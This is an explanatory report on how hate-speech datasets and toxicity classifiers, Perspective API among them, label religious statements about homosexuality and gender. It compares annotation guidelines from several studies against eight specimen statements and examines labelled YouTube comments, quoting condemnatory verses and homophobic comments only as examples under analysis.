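# How hate-speech datasets and toxicity classifiers label religious statements on homosexuality and gender

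## From a religious statement to a label or a score

A hate-speech dataset is a collection of texts, usually comments or social-media posts, that people have labelled as hateful or not, following written rules. A toxicity classifier is a program, usually trained on such a dataset, that scores new texts by how abusive readers would find them. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes how publishers such as the New York Times built one such classifier into their comment systems. Social scientists used it to measure abuse at scale, and AI developers used it to filter training text for language models and then to grade the models' output.

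Religious statements about homosexuality and gender are a hard case for both datasets and classifiers. Many believers regard "Homosexual acts are sinful" as ordinary moral teaching, much like a sentence about adultery, while many gay readers see it as an attack on them. The label it receives depends on earlier decisions about which texts to collect, what instructions to give annotators, whom to hire as annotators, how to combine their votes and where to set the cut-off.

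### How a text gets its label

Building a dataset starts with collecting text. For *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) took 1.8 million online forum comments from the archive of Civil Comments, a commenting plug-in. They worked at Jigsaw, the Google unit that also ran Perspective API, the classifier in the New York Times example. For *Annotating for Hate Speech*, Assimakopoulos, Vella Muskat and colleagues (2020) used about 2,200 comments posted under Maltese news reports on migrants and on LGBTIQ+ matters. Both datasets consist of people arguing about the news, so they include text from a catechism only if a commenter pasted it in.

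Annotators, whom some papers call raters, then read each text and label it, following written instructions called the annotation guideline. Borkan and colleagues had their annotators choose among "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic", and answer further questions about subtypes such as insult or threat. The annotators did not have to judge whether a comment was true, or whether its writer sincerely held it as a matter of faith.

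Several annotators read the same comment, and the dataset's makers combine their answers into one number. TensorFlow, which distributes a version of the Civil Comments data, defines that number as the fraction of annotators who assigned the attribute. If seven out of ten call a comment toxic, its value is 0.7. In the public competition that Jigsaw ran on this data, comments with a value of 0.5 or above were labeled toxic, according to the dataset card for Hugging Face's *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*. The first comment shown on that card had four annotators. With four annotators, a comment that two call toxic gets the same label as one that all four call toxic.

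Agreement between annotators depends partly on the questions they are asked. Assimakopoulos and colleagues gave fifteen comments to 24 people. Half of them marked each comment as hate speech or not, using the definition in the Maltese Criminal Code. The other half answered smaller questions: whether the attitude was negative, whether it targeted an individual or a group, whether it was expressed through insult, stereotype, suggestion or threat, and whether any suggestion called for violence. The researchers then used those answers to decide whether each comment was hate speech. On a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the yes/no group scored 0.54 and the other group 0.69. Fifteen comments are very few, and the researchers chose them with migrants in mind, so the figures apply only loosely to religious statements. Still, asking only "is this hate speech?" seems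 to create some additional disagreement.

### How a classifier gets its score

Engineers train a classifier by giving it labelled texts, comparing its predictions with the labels, and adjusting it repeatedly until the two are close. The classifier learns whatever patterns most easily predict the labels. Borkan and colleagues warn that these are often simple associations, such as one between the word "gay" and abuse. Given a new text, the trained classifier returns a number between 0 and 1.

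Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Toxic Bias*, describe Perspective's toxicity score as an estimated probability that people will perceive a comment as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues explain that a score of 0.8 does not mean eight readers in ten would object, because the scores track neither the severity of a text nor the share of annotators who would condemn it. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set in which half the texts were toxic. By comparison, 8% of the comments that Borkan and colleagues collected were toxic.

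Anyone who acts on a score has to pick a threshold, the value above which a text is flagged. Nogara and colleagues put the usual range at 0.5 to 0.7, and they cite a study of ethnic insults on YouTube that used a threshold as high as 0.9 on a related score. A sentence that scores 0.6 can therefore count as toxic in one study but not in another. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often did not report the threshold they chose.

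The score also depends on things that have little to do with meaning. Nogara and colleagues used Perspective to score German tweets about vaccines and English translations of the same tweets. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. They also cite earlier work in which reordering a sentence, or switching it between active and passive, changed the score significantly. English Bibles word the same verse in many ways, so a score for one translation may not hold for another.

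The date of a Perspective score also matters, because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing a log of the changes, and users could not keep to a fixed version. Hartmann and colleagues recount that when researchers rescored one well-known collection of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. Nobody will be able to repeat such a check after 31 December 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the service's last day. Some newer systems are language models that label a text using a written policy supplied with it, so whoever writes the policy chooses the definition.

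### Hate speech, toxicity and identity attack

Hate speech is speech that attacks or demeans people because of a protected trait, such as race, religion or sexual orientation. The exact definition varies between datasets, and legal definitions tend to be narrower than everyday use. Assimakopoulos and colleagues tie the legal sense to incitement to discriminatory hatred against a legally protected group. They use Cortese's four-point scale of discriminatory talk, which runs from unintentional discrimination to conscious discrimination, incitement to hatred and finally incitement to violence. Most current laws cover only the two kinds of incitement, but annotators often label the milder kinds as hate speech too.

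A comment can be toxic without involving a protected trait. Perspective API's page *How it Works* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and that will probably drive somebody out of the conversation. Read strictly, this definition requires both conditions, but Hartmann and colleagues compared it with the annotation scheme and found that the scheme required only one. This difference could decide how a religious statement is labelled. A calm, courteous "Homosexual acts are sinful" is hard to call rude, but it may well drive a gay reader away. It would then count as toxic under the annotation scheme but not under the public definition.

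Identity attack is a sub-label of toxicity for negative or hateful comments about people because of their identity. Researchers often use it as a proxy for hate speech, but it is unclear how well the two match, because Jigsaw defined each of Perspective's sub-labels in a single sentence and, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, never explained how they relate to one another or to overall toxicity.

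The three labels can differ for a single sentence, such as "Being gay is a sin." An annotator could reasonably call it toxic, because some readers would leave a discussion over it, and also an identity attack, because it is negative about people for what they are. The same annotator, using the legal sense of hate speech, could decide that it isn't hate speech, since the speaker has not urged anyone to hate or exclude gay people. That decision may change if the guideline counts demeaning a group as hate speech.

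### Eight specimen statements

The statements in the table are illustrations and do not come from any dataset. The columns describe the statements, not labels anyone has given them. An identity term is a word that names a group, such as "gay", "transgender" or "Christian".

| | Statement | Target | What the speaker is doing | Identity term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | "Homosexual acts are sinful" | Act | Teaching | "homosexual", applied to acts |
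| S2 | "Being gay is a sin" | Person, or a state of the person | Teaching | "gay" |
| S3 | Leviticus 18:22, the ban on a man lying with a man as with a woman, quoted without comment | Act | Quoting | None for sexual orientation |
| S4 | Catechism of the Catholic Church, paragraphs 2357 to 2359 | Acts and inclination; persons, with a call for respect | Teaching and exhorting | "homosexual" |
| S5 | "Wives, submit to your husbands" (after Ephesians 5:22) | Role | Exhorting | "wives", "husbands" |
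| S6 | Leviticus 20:13, which sets death as the penalty for sex between men | Act, with a penalty that falls on persons | Quoting a law | None for sexual orientation |
| S7 | "God created only male and female" | Nobody by name | Teaching | "male", "female" |
| S8 | "God made me gay and loves me" | The speaker | Testifying | "gay" |

S1 and S2 differ by a few words, and much of the argument over labels is about those words. Many Christians insist that condemning an act is different from condemning the person who commits it. Critics answer that nobody hears that difference when the act is closely tied to who they are.

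The catechism makes the fullest attempt to separate acts from persons. Paragraph 2357 calls homosexual acts "intrinsically disordered" and contrary to the natural law, and says they cannot be approved under any circumstances. Paragraph 2358, in the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops' *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, says that people with homosexual tendencies "must be accepted with respect, compassion, and sensitivity" and that believers should avoid every sign of unjust discrimination against them. Paragraph 2359 adds a call to chastity. The Diocese of Rockford's *Our Christian Goal is to Seek Order over Disorder* concedes that many people recoil at "intrinsically disordered" and replies that the phrase concerns acts and never persons. That defence fits 2357 better than 2358, which calls the inclination itself "objectively disordered", because an inclination is much closer to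 the person than an act is.

S4 is even harder to measure because Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of any text, a limit that, according to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw left out of its published documentation. Paragraph 2357 alone is longer than that, so anyone who submitted all three paragraphs as one text would have received a score for the condemnation that didn't take the later call for respect into account.

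The two verses from Leviticus are difficult to label because people can mean different things by quoting them. A historian, a preacher, an atheist mocking the Bible and a stranger replying to a photograph of two grooms can all post Leviticus 20:13 word for word. Cortese's scale puts suggestions that members of a minority be executed at the top, so a post endorsing the death penalty in the verse belongs there, while the historian's quotation hardly belongs on the scale at all. Perspective could not tell these posts apart because it processed only the text, without the speaker, target or conversation, and gave the same words the same score wherever they appeared.

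S5 and S7 contain no insult and don't mention homosexuality. A reader might object to the place S5 gives women in marriage, and a transgender or nonbinary reader might object that S7 leaves no room for people like them. An annotator checking only for slurs, threats and insults would flag neither statement, so both are useful for testing how far a guideline reaches beyond open abuse. S8 tests for the opposite error, wrongly flagging a supportive statement. It is the only specimen that affirms a gay person, but it contains the same word as S2.

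Comparable teachings exist outside Christianity. Leviticus is part of the Torah, so S3 and S6 were Jewish scripture first. Orthodox Judaism maintains the prohibition on sex between men but does not apply the penalty in practice, while Reform Judaism no longer upholds the prohibition. In Islam, classical jurists based a similar prohibition largely on the Quran's account of the people of Lot, and many Muslims read verse 4:34 as giving husbands authority over their wives. Even so, language technology research has focused more on the Bible. Hutchinson (2024), in *Modeling the Sacred*, searched the field's main archive of papers and got at least 1,920 results for "bible", compared with at most 547 for "quran" and 153 for "torah". Most of the Bible papers he examined used it as convenient text for translation and similar tasks, and they seldom mentioned that it is a religious book.

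### False positives, false negatives and the reference label

To say that a classifier made a mistake, a researcher needs a reference label, the label treated as correct. A false positive is a text that the classifier flags although its reference label is not toxic or hateful. A false negative is a text that the classifier passes although its reference label is toxic or hateful. Almost anyone would call a flag on S8 a false positive. Jigsaw found this kind of error in its early evaluations, where "I am a gay man" scored as toxic.

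Suppose that ten annotators read S1 and four call it toxic. The merged value is 0.4, so the reference label is "not toxic", and a classifier that gives S1 a score of 0.6, against a threshold of 0.5, has produced a false positive. If one of the other six annotators were replaced by someone who calls S1 toxic, the value would rise to 0.5 and the reference label would become "toxic", though neither the sentence nor the classifiers had changed. The score of 0.6 would then be correct, and a second classifier's score of 0.3, previously correct, would be a false negative.

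Borkan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, warning that their measures of bias assume reliable labels and that this significant assumption fails in some uses. To reduce the problem, they add a test set of artificial sentences written to be clearly toxic or clearly harmless, and they have many annotators read each real comment. Neither step helps much with S1. The artificial sentences exclude contested statements by design, and using more annotators gives a more precise measure of how people split but doesn't settle who is right.

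If reasonable readers disagree, one alternative is to drop the single reference label. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that tuning classifiers such as Perspective to individual users could improve their accuracy by 86% on average. A gain that large suggests that much apparent machine error is a mismatch between one person's standard and the average of everyone else's.

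In some studies, the reference labels came from a classifier rather than from people. Hartmann and colleagues describe datasets whose makers turned Perspective's scores into labels using a threshold such as 0.7, then treated those labels as the correct answers for training and testing other systems. In such a test, a "false positive" on a Bible verse would mean only that the tested system had flagged a verse that Perspective scored below the threshold.

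## What general hate-speech guidelines say about religious statements

Most hate-speech datasets are general-purpose, covering abuse against many groups with one set of annotation instructions. Those instructions usually list religion as a protected trait, alongside race and gender. This helps annotators judge comments about Muslims or Catholics, but not comments that Muslims or Catholics make as a matter of doctrine. Two datasets do have a rule or an example about religious speech itself, but their guidance conflicts.

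### Scripture as neutral, hellfire as hateful

Khan, Shahzad and Malik (2021), in *Hate-Speech Detection in Roman-Urdu*, built a dataset of about 5,000 tweets in Urdu typed with Latin letters. Two annotators independently labelled a tenth of the tweets and drafted rules as they went, and the researchers merged their drafts. Under the merged rules, any quotation from "a religious scripture or prophet, saints, gurus" is neutral, the label for text that is neither offensive nor hateful.

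The refined guidelines keep this rule and illustrate it with "Make the world peaceful", which would be neutral even without an exemption for scripture. Khan and colleagues give no example of a verse that condemns anyone. Taken literally, though, the rule also covers such verses, including Leviticus 20:13.

The refined version also adds a limit by counting a misquotation of scripture as hostile if its content is hostile or disrespectful. Its example is the claim that Islam commands discrimination against non-Muslims, which describes a religion more than it quotes a text. A critic of Islam and a hardline preacher could both say it. The rule is hard for annotators to apply, because they have to know what the scripture says and decide whether the tweet reports it fairly.

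The order of the steps strengthens the exemption. Annotators first decide whether a tweet is neutral or hostile. Only hostile tweets go on to a later stage, where annotators are told to look for aggression or hatred in the speaker's attitude and label the tweet offensive or hateful. An accurate quotation from scripture never reaches that stage, so annotators don't consider why someone posted it. The guidelines also treat each sentence separately from what came before and after it, and the researchers had already removed replies and retweets.

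The rule exempts quoted text but not religious claims in the speaker's own words, and a speaker's religious motive makes no difference. The examples of hateful text include a tweet calling killing Jews an act of virtue.

*Deradicalizing YouTube* (Albadi, Kurdi and Mishra, 2022) covers 3,000 Arabic videos about Muslims, Christians, Jews, atheists, Sunnis and Shias. It defines religious hate speech as speech that is insulting, offensive or hurtful and that aims to incite hatred, discrimination or violence against people for their beliefs or lack of belief. The examples given to annotators classified a documentary about Jewish culture as non-hateful and a video promoting the belief that disbelievers will burn in hell as hateful.

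Many verses of the Quran describe disbelievers burning in hell. A tweet quoting such a verse is neutral under the Roman Urdu rule, but a YouTube video of a cleric teaching the same verse is hateful under the Arabic example. The two rules don't strictly contradict each other, because Khan and colleagues judge a single sentence without its context and Albadi and colleagues judge the apparent purpose of a whole video. But a cleric who recites the verse and then says he believes it is both quoting and teaching it, and I see no way to read the two guidelines so that they give him the same label.

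The hellfire example also goes further than the definition it illustrates, which requires an intention to incite. The doctrine says that God will punish disbelievers after death and doesn't require the viewer to do anything. A defender of the example could answer that telling people their neighbours deserve eternal torture is likely to affect how they treat those neighbours. The setting makes that answer somewhat more plausible. Albadi and colleagues report that five countries in the region treat leaving one's religion as a capital crime, and about a third of the videos their annotators marked as hateful targeted atheists.

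Both teams report high agreement between annotators. Khan and colleagues got 0.87 for distinguishing neutral from hostile, using two annotators, one of whom was an author. Albadi and colleagues got an average of 0.84 on a score that gives more weight to annotators who did well on test questions. Two of the authors had set the answers to those questions beforehand, and annotators who scored below 80% were excluded. This screening removes careless annotators, but it can also remove people who disagree with the set answers. If one of the test videos was a sermon about hell and the set answer was "hateful", an annotator who considered it ordinary preaching would have lost marks. Neither team reports how often scripture or doctrine came up, so the figures don't show that annotators found the religious cases easy.

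Albadi and colleagues covered only hatred of religious groups, so none of their labels apply directly to homosexuality or gender. By analogy, a video promoting the belief that gay people will burn in hell would count as hateful. "Being gay is a sin" is one inference away from that belief, since most traditions that teach hell hold that sin leads there.

### Guidelines with no rule for religious speech

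*Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum* (de Gibert, Perez and colleagues, 2018) uses a much shorter rule to label 10,568 sentences from the white-nationalist forum Stormfront. A sentence is hate speech if it is a deliberate attack, targets a specific group of people, and is motivated by aspects of the group's identity. The guidelines don't mention scripture, doctrine or sincere belief.

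In one of de Gibert and colleagues' examples, the writer calls Islam a false and crude religion that appeals to crude people such as Arabs. They label this as hate because it brands all Arabs as crude, and they don't comment on the phrase "false religion". Calling a religion false would probably not have been enough on its own. That makes sense because the rule is about attacks on people, and because most religions imply that the others are mistaken.

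Whether "Homosexual acts are sinful" counts as hate speech depends on whether it is an "attack". De Gibert and colleagues admit that this condition "still lacks robustness and a proper definition", and they leave open whether an objective fact that undermines a group's honour could be an attack. Doctrine is even harder to classify, because believers and non-believers disagree about whether the sentence states such a fact.

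These guidelines handled context better than most. Annotators could see the rest of a post and earlier posts in the thread, and they had a special label, RELATION, for sentences that amount to hate speech only in combination. In one example, a sentence uses an anti-gay slur about two black men holding hands. That sentence alone is not hate speech under the guidelines, because a slur by itself doesn't establish a deliberate attack. The next sentences celebrate that the two men won't have children, and together the sentences are hate speech. A verse from Leviticus followed by "you have been warned" would fit the same label.

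Other teams use an existing definition. For *MexHat*, Tlelo-Coyotecatl and Escalante (2026) labelled 1,378 short clips from Mexican YouTube videos, many of them comedy sketches, opinion videos and soap operas. They used the United Nations definition of hate speech, which covers communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of who they are. The definition names religion and gender, but it covers sexual orientation only through its final phrase, "other identity factor". The researchers did give annotators a subcategory for sexism and attacks on LGBTQ+ people. They describe no rule for religious speech.

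The UN definition is broad, counting "discriminatory language" as hate speech even if the speaker doesn't intend harm or urge anyone to act. *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used the same definition to select datasets for a survey of hate-speech data in eight languages, and it covered many of the field's datasets, 75 in all.

*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Rahman, Murthy and colleagues, 2021) split the labeling decision into steps. Annotators first looked for language that demeans a demographic group or incites violence against it, then identified the group, highlighting the words that justified each answer. They then decided whether the tweet was hateful. For "Homosexual acts are sinful", an annotator could highlight "sinful" as the demeaning language and "homosexual" as the target, and together these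 would qualify the statement as hate speech. The procedure has no obvious place to record that "homosexual" describes acts rather than a group of people.

Some guidelines make it hard for a polite statement to count as hate speech. For *Emojis as Anchors to Detect Arabic Offensive Language and Hate Speech* (2022), annotators first sorted 12,698 Arabic tweets into clean and offensive, and only the 4,463 offensive ones were then checked for hate speech. A calmly worded doctrine that an annotator marks as clean therefore can't be labeled hate speech, whatever it teaches. The paper's definition of hate speech lists religion and gender as examples of group traits, but not sexual orientation.

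*BEEP! Korean Corpus of Online News Comments for Toxic Speech Detection* (2020) has no rule on religion in its definition of hate, but the middle of its three categories seems to suit religious statements about homosexuality and gender. Comments that severely insult or attack someone are labeled hate, while those that attack a person or group implicitly but could still count as free speech are labeled "offensive but not hate". About a third of the comments received this middle label. It lets annotators record that "Homosexual acts are sinful" hurts people without equating it with a slur. Anyone who later merges the three categories into two has to decide whether such statements count as hate.

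### Four guidelines applied to the specimen statements

The table applies four sets of rules to the eight specimen statements. The entries are this report's interpretations, not labels assigned by annotators.

In the Maltese column, Assimakopoulos and colleagues labelled a statement as hate speech if their annotators' answers indicated that it was negative, targeted a minority group or its members, and contained a suggestion or a threat.

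| | Roman Urdu rules (Khan and colleagues) | Forum rules (de Gibert and colleagues) | Maltese questions (Assimakopoulos and colleagues) | UN definition (Tlelo-Coyotecatl and Escalante) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 "Homosexual acts are sinful" | Unclear: information, or negativity about a community | Unclear: depends on "attack" | Not hate speech: no suggestion or threat | Unclear: depends on whether acts count as identity |
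| S2 "Being gay is a sin" | Hostile, probably offensive and not hateful | Hate speech if calling a group sinful is an attack | Not hate speech: no suggestion or threat | Hate speech if "sin" is pejorative |
| S3 Leviticus 18:22 | Neutral: quotation | Not hate speech on its own | Unclear: a ban might count as a suggestion | Unclear: no group named |
| S4 Catechism 2357 to 2359 | Unclear: official teaching, but not scripture | Varies by sentence | Unclear: mixed attitude | Unclear: "disordered" beside a call for respect |
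| S5 "Wives, submit to your husbands" | Neutral: quotation | Not hate speech: no attack | Unclear: a suggestion, but perhaps not a negative attitude | Hate speech if the command is discriminatory |
| S6 Leviticus 20:13 | Neutral: quotation | Unclear alone; hate speech beside an endorsement | Hate speech if the penalty counts as a suggestion | Probably hate speech |
| S7 "God created only male and female" | Neutral, unless it is a hostile misquotation | Not hate speech: no attack | Not hate speech: no suggestion or threat | Unclear: depends on "discriminatory" |
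| S8 "God made me gay and loves me" | Neutral | Not hate speech | Not hate speech | Not hate speech |

The four guidelines clearly agree only on S8. They differ most over S6, the harshest text in the set, which is neutral under the Roman Urdu rules and probably hate speech under the UN definition. Oddly, a verse prescribing death is neutral under the Roman Urdu rules, while the much milder "Homosexual acts are sinful", which contains no quotation, might count as hostile.

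S4 is hard for all of them. The catechism is official teaching but not scripture, and it's unclear whether an annotator would treat it as the words of saints or prophets. It also combines a call for respect with the word "disordered". Assimakopoulos and colleagues discuss a similar comment, whose writer wants children to respect everyone and then calls teaching about gender diversity "too complicated and abnormal". They place it on the scale of discriminatory talk despite its opening. A Catholic would object that "disordered" in the catechism has a more technical meaning than the commenter's "abnormal", but the annotation questions give annotators no way to account for that objection.

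The researchers also include a comment similar to S7. It says that people marry for love, then adds that swans mate for life, "male and female, not male and male". They consider it borderline because it expresses more than one attitude. S7 is shorter and doesn't mention marriage, so an annotator has even less information to judge it by. Genesis says that God created people male and female. The speaker in S7 added the word "only", and under the Roman Urdu rules an annotator who found that disrespectful could call the sentence a hostile misquotation.

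Somebody has to turn the annotators' answers into a label, so an "unclear" entry doesn't stay unclear in the finished dataset. In the Mexican data, two people labelled each clip, and they disagreed on about a third of the clips. When they disagreed, hate speech took priority over the milder labels. Tlelo-Coyotecatl and Escalante say they used this rule to make sure every category had examples.

If four in ten annotators would call S1 hate speech, it has a 64% chance of being labeled hate speech when two randomly chosen annotators read it and one vote is enough. With three annotators and a majority vote, the chance falls to 35%, even though the sentence, the definition and the population of annotators are the same.

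### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

Much of this uncertainty arises because dataset makers often don't choose between prescriptive and descriptive annotation, a distinction Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) draw in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. Under a prescriptive guideline, annotators apply a given rule whether or not they agree with it. Under a descriptive guideline, they report their own views, and differences between them are part of the result.

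A prescriptive guideline could settle how to label S1 and S2, for example by telling annotators to mark condemnation of same-sex acts as not hateful and condemnation of gay people as hateful. An annotator who found S1 deeply hurtful would still have to mark it as not hateful. If the guideline instead counted condemnation of the acts as hateful, a devout annotator would have to mark his own church's teaching as hate speech. High agreement under either rule would show only that the annotators had followed instructions.

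The advantage of a written belief, as Röttger and colleagues point out, is that people can examine and dispute it. Anyone who dislikes the Roman Urdu exemption, for example, knows which line to object to. The disadvantage is that somebody has to choose the belief, and they warn that minority views can be left out if the people who hold them have no part in the process. Gay people and conservative believers could both reasonably worry about that here.

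Descriptive annotation treats S1 more like a survey question. If 40% of annotators find the sentence hateful, the finding is 40%, and reducing it to a yes or no discards the information the annotation was meant to collect. The toxicity question in the Civil Comments data is closer to this approach because it concerns how readers would react. But Röttger and colleagues estimate that representing a population's views takes dozens, if not hundreds, of annotators per text, and the datasets above that report their annotator numbers used two or three per item.

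The population the annotators represent also matters. Tonneau and colleagues found that English-language hate-speech datasets systematically lack information on where their texts and annotators come from, and stress that a statement can seem hateful in one culture and not in another. A descriptive label on a religious teaching is hard to interpret without that information, because "four in ten found it hateful" would mean something different in Lahore than in Amsterdam.

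Röttger and colleagues tested the distinction by giving the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people. One group said whether they personally found each post hateful. Another applied detailed guidelines. A control group decided whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, using only a short definition. Agreement was 0.20 for personal opinion, 0.78 for detailed guidelines and 0.15 for the short definition.

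The control group matters most for religious statements. Its members thought they were applying a standard, but they agreed with one another no better than people giving their own opinions, and the two groups' disagreements did not differ systematically. On doctrine, the UN definition and the three conditions of de Gibert and colleagues are closer to a short definition than to a detailed guideline. De Gibert and colleagues supply worked examples, and their annotators reached agreement of about 0.63, but none of the examples deals with a teaching about sin. A label on S1 from such a dataset therefore probably reflects what the annotator thinks about homosexuality and religion, even though it looks like the application of a rule.

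The experiment is small, and Röttger and colleagues don't report results for religious posts. Other evidence suggests that a detailed procedure isn't always enough to produce agreement. Rahman and colleagues broke the task into steps and required reasons, and their annotators were consistent with themselves 94.5% of the time. But the score for agreement between annotators was only 0.16, with matching answers 72% of the time, almost exactly the result of Röttger and colleagues' control group. Rahman and colleagues argue that this kind of score is misleadingly low when one label is much rarer than the other, and an alternative measure gave 0.58. The two studies also used different tweets, so the comparison is unreliable. I suspect that structure helps with threats and slurs but does little for a statement like S1, because two annotators can follow the same steps and still disagree about whether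 "sinful" demeans anyone.

The Maltese study gives some evidence of how that happens. Some annotators told the researchers afterwards that they had been tempted to rate a comment as negative because they disagreed with its writer. They had a fairly detailed set of questions, the first of which concerned only the commenter's attitude. To someone who supports same-sex marriage, S1 is plainly negative, but a believer might call it neutral, or even loving, because they consider a warning kind.

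Which kind of guideline is better depends on the use. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends prescriptive guidelines for a content-moderation system. That seems right, because a platform has to treat the same verse the same way every time. A researcher who wants to know how people perceive religious condemnation needs descriptive guidelines, which record annotators' opinions. Problems arise when someone then uses those opinions as rulings.

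### Should scripture be exempt?

Khan and colleagues state their exemption without defending it, but it has a reasonable defence. An annotator who sees only a quoted verse in a single tweet can't tell whether the person quoting it is a scholar or a bully. Labelling every instance as neutral avoids guessing, and it avoids training a classifier on hundreds of examples that would teach it to treat the language of the Bible or the Quran itself as a sign of hatred.

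Without an exemption, annotators also have to decide which parts of other people's holy books are hateful. To do this well, they would need to know whether a community reads a verse literally, treats it as history or has set it aside, as with the death penalty in Leviticus. Crowd workers who spend a minute or so on each item are unlikely to know this. A flat exemption also treats the Quran, the Gita and the Bible alike. Without one, annotators are likely to be more forgiving of their own scripture than of somebody else's, which could easily produce labels that favour one religion in a dataset drawn from India and Pakistan.

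The main objection to the exemption for quotations is that people use quotations to threaten. Under the exemption, Leviticus 20:13 gets the same label whether it is posted under a gay couple's wedding photograph or quoted in a lecture note. Worse, a person who wants to threaten gay people can do so safely by copying a verse accurately.

A flat rule protecting religious quotations can also treat similar statements differently. "Homosexual acts are sinful" and Leviticus 18:22 express much the same condemnation, but only the verse is certain to be protected. The limits of the protection are also unclear. The Roman Urdu rule extends to saints and gurus, and some gurus are alive and use social media. Annotators who read the rule literally would have to label a living preacher's call for violence neutral if a follower quoted it, and someone would have to decide which preachers qualify.

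Under the Roman Urdu rules, quoting a verse that condemns unbelievers is neutral, while saying that Islam commands discrimination against unbelievers is hostile. A person who objects to a harsh verse can therefore get a worse label than a person who posts it with approval. Together, the two rules protect the text more than the people it condemns, though protecting Muslims from false claims about their religion is a good reason to have a rule on misquotation, particularly where they are a minority.

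I think the objections rule out a flat exemption, but the defence still justifies a presumption. An annotator could treat a bare quotation as neutral unless the surrounding conversation shows that someone is aiming it at a person or group, or endorsing a penalty. De Gibert and colleagues already provide most of what this requires through their RELATION label and access to earlier posts. Albadi and colleagues provide the rest by judging a video by its apparent purpose. Their hellfire example shows the risk of going too far, because an annotator can easily move from asking what a preacher is trying to do to asking whether the doctrine is acceptable.

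Annotators need more context to apply a presumption than an exemption, including the thread, the image and some idea of who is addressing whom. Many datasets no longer contain this information by the time annotation begins. The Roman Urdu data no longer includes the replies, so annotators could not apply a presumption even if the guidelines contained one. A presumption would also not cover S1 and S2, because neither quotes any scripture word for word.

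## Labels given to scripture and to "sin" in datasets on anti-gay speech

Some researchers have built datasets specifically to study hostility towards gay and transgender people. Two of these teams published religious statements with the labels they gave them, which shows how they applied their guidelines. Together they published only about a dozen such statements, chosen as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often similar statements got the same label.

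### Religious comments under YouTube videos

Chakravarthi, Priyadharshini and colleagues (2021), in *Dataset for Identification of Homophobia and Transophobia in Multilingual YouTube Comments*, labelled 15,141 comments, of which 4,946 are in English, 4,161 are in Tamil and 6,034 mix the two. They began with videos likely to attract abuse, such as "gay prank" videos and discussions of legalising homosexuality, to make sure they had enough of it to study.

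The annotators first sorted comments into homophobic, transphobic and neither. They then divided the homophobic and transphobic comments into derogation (insults and demeaning claims) and threatening language, and the rest into counter speech (arguments against abuse), hope speech (offers of support) and everything else.

All the annotators identified as LGBT+ or as allies. Three members of an LGBT+ society at an Irish university labelled the English comments, and seven Tamil-English bilinguals labelled the other comments. The Tamil volunteers had half an hour of training, with videos explaining what LGBT+ means and whether being LGBT+ is normal or abnormal. More than 20 other volunteers dropped out early.

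Chakravarthi and colleagues chose annotators this way because they had found that untrained crowd workers struggled to recognise homophobia, partly because of their own prejudices. That worry is reasonable, but the group probably contained few people, if any, who consider homosexual acts sinful, so the labels show how LGBT+ people and their allies read religious comments. The agreement scores (0.67 for English, 0.76 for Tamil and 0.54 for the mixed comments) measure consistency within that fairly like-minded group.

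At least three annotators read each comment. When they disagreed, they discussed it in an online meeting with the researchers, overseen by the first author, who had designed the categories. If they still couldn't agree, the researchers discarded the comment. This could easily have removed the most contested religious statements. The researchers don't report how many comments they discarded for this reason, only totals that also include comments in the wrong language.

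The table shows six religious comments that they printed, with the reasons they gave for the labels.

| Comment | Label | Researchers' reason |
|---|---|---|
| A saying that Adam's partner is Eve, not Steve | Homophobic derogation | Uses "bible mythology" against LGB people |
| An appeal to read the Bible, with a warning that Jesus is "coming soon to destroy your country" | Homophobic threatening | Threatens LGB people using "Biblical mythology" |
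| A question asking why people who accept the birth of the god Ayyappan demean homosexuality | Counter speech | Ayyappan is the son of two male gods |
| A complaint that people pray to a stone image of Ardhanarishvara, who is both male and female, but mistreat such people in life | Counter speech | Uses common religious beliefs to change opinions |
| "God will be with you" | Hope speech | Supports the reader |
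| "God bless you sister", followed by a statement that everyone is a child of God | Hope speech | Gives hope to vulnerable people |

Religious language alone didn't make a comment count as homophobic. Chakravarthi and colleagues found that most hope speech invoked God or told stories of LGBT+ mythological figures. "God made me gay and loves me" (S8) would fit this category, which also includes a comment from someone who says he is gay and loves the videos.

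They also compared religions. Commenters used Christianity both for and against LGBT+ people, while Islam and Hinduism appeared in derogatory and threatening comments. No comment used Tamil Shaivism or Tamil Vaishnavism against LGBT+ people, but this finding depends on treating these two traditions as separate from Hinduism, which many Hindus would not do. The researchers' examples of hope speech include a story from the Hindu epic Mahabharata in which the hero Arjuna lives for a time as a transgender person.

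### Do the definitions support the labels?

Chakravarthi and colleagues define derogation to include slurs, stereotypes and unfavourable moral judgments about gay people, as well as subtler expressions of "contempt or disapproval". The Adam and Steve comment contains no slur or stereotype, but it expresses disapproval. The definition supports the label if disapproving of same-sex couples amounts to disapproving of gay people.

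But the researchers give a different reason for calling the comment derogatory. They say it uses the Bible against LGB people, although their definition doesn't mention the Bible or religion. An annotator who applied their reason as a rule would label any verse, including Leviticus 18:22 (S3), derogatory when someone used it against gay people. Under the Roman Urdu guidelines, which exempt quotations from scripture, the same comment would be neutral. A Christian might also object to the word "mythology", although the researchers use it for Hindu stories too.

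"Being gay is a sin" (S2) would be derogation because it is an unfavourable moral judgment about gay people. "Homosexual acts are sinful" (S1) is less clearly derogation, because the definition concerns disapproval of people. Given their label on the Adam and Steve comment, these annotators would probably have called S1 derogation too.

The label on the second comment is harder to defend. A comment counts as threatening only if it implies an intent or desire to harm LGB people, or supports or incites violence against them. This comment says Jesus will destroy an entire country, which would include its straight people. The commenter doesn't offer to do anything or ask anyone else to act.

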